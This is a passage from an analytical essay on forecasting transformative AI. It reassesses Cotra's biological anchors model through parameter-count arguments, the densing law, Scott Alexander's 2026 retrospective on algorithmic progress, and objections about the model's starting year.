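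Her distribution also allows for small models. It extends about three powers of ten below its centre, and 1.6 trillion parameters is 2.3 powers of ten below. A transformative model of that size would be surprising on her assumptions, but not impossible. The evidence is better read as a reason to lower the centre than as a reason to reject the whole range.

Loss extrapolation also implies that current models are too small. Under the refit, a dense model with 4.7 trillion parameters has a parameter term of 0.019 nats, about four times the median target of 0.0045. At the median slowdown factor, an expert would recognise its writing as a model's within about 5,000 tokens, a little less than one scientific paper, however much text it had trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would take about 1,250 tokens, or two pages. Models can evidently do hours of useful programming even though an expert could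 recognise their writing within a few pages. This supports Barnett and Besiroglu's view that imitation is harder than useful work and that their result is an upper bound.

The number of parameters needed for a given capability may also be falling. Li discusses the densing law, the claim that the capability developers can get from each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, a hundredfold shortage of parameters would disappear in two years. Benjamin and Lawrence consider the original evidence for this law very suspect and suggest that it may partly reflect developers using more compute to train small models. But longer training can reduce the parameters needed by at most about eightfold, or three doublings, so a trend lasting more than a year would need another cause.

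Factual knowledge shows no such trend. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled hardly any more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence tried to overturn an earlier version of this result in several ways and couldn't. A forecaster who thinks a transformative model must store an enormous amount of knowledge in its parameters therefore has some grounds for assuming a fixed size requirement, though the obvious objection is that a model can look facts up.

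### The 2026 retrospective

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, returned to Cotra's report in February 2026 and argued that its main error was the rate of algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked a successor to Cotra's model against Epoch's data. Both models had effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. When Crox put the measured rates into the successor model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

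Cotra based her rate mainly on a study of how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell. Later research found much slower progress on easy tasks like this one than at the frontier. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

At the measured rate, model size makes little difference to the date. The medium-horizon requirement of 2 × 10^35 FLOP is 11.8 powers of ten above GPT-3's 3 × 10^23, a gap that takes 21 years to close if training compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and 11 or 12 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7. If the right model is ten times smaller than Cotra assumed, the requirement falls by a factor of 63, which brings the date forward by just over three years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one. Alexander similarly says that keeping only one of the anchors, the human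 brain with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly change the forecast.

His treatment of horizons is less convincing. He takes METR's results to rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours and haven't transformed anything. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, which is different from Cotra's effective horizon. A language model trained mostly with a horizon of about a second can do work that lasts hours. If anything, this suggests that training with short horizons can achieve more than she feared.

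David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, raised a different objection, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 powers of ten worse than the brain, give or take one, from comparisons such as a dialysis machine with a kidney and a solar panel with a leaf. (Only one power of ten enters her central model size.) Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these comparisons do not depend on the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet her forecast treats the result as the state of the art in 2020 and applies algorithmic progress from that year on.

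The objection matters more at the corrected rate of progress. If nobody can say which year's algorithms the estimate describes, the starting date could be badly wrong. A 20-year error changes the result by a factor of about 200 if algorithms improve by 30 per cent a year, and by a factor of more than a billion if they improve by 200 per cent a year. Alexander replaces the rate but keeps the old starting point, so he could get a sensible date partly by luck.

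Cotra had one check based on the algorithms of 2020, a loose comparison of existing AI systems with animals, which Alexander covered in an earlier post, *Biological Anchors* (2022). Because of this comparison, the starting point isn't completely arbitrary, but the comparison can't fix it to within a few powers of ten.
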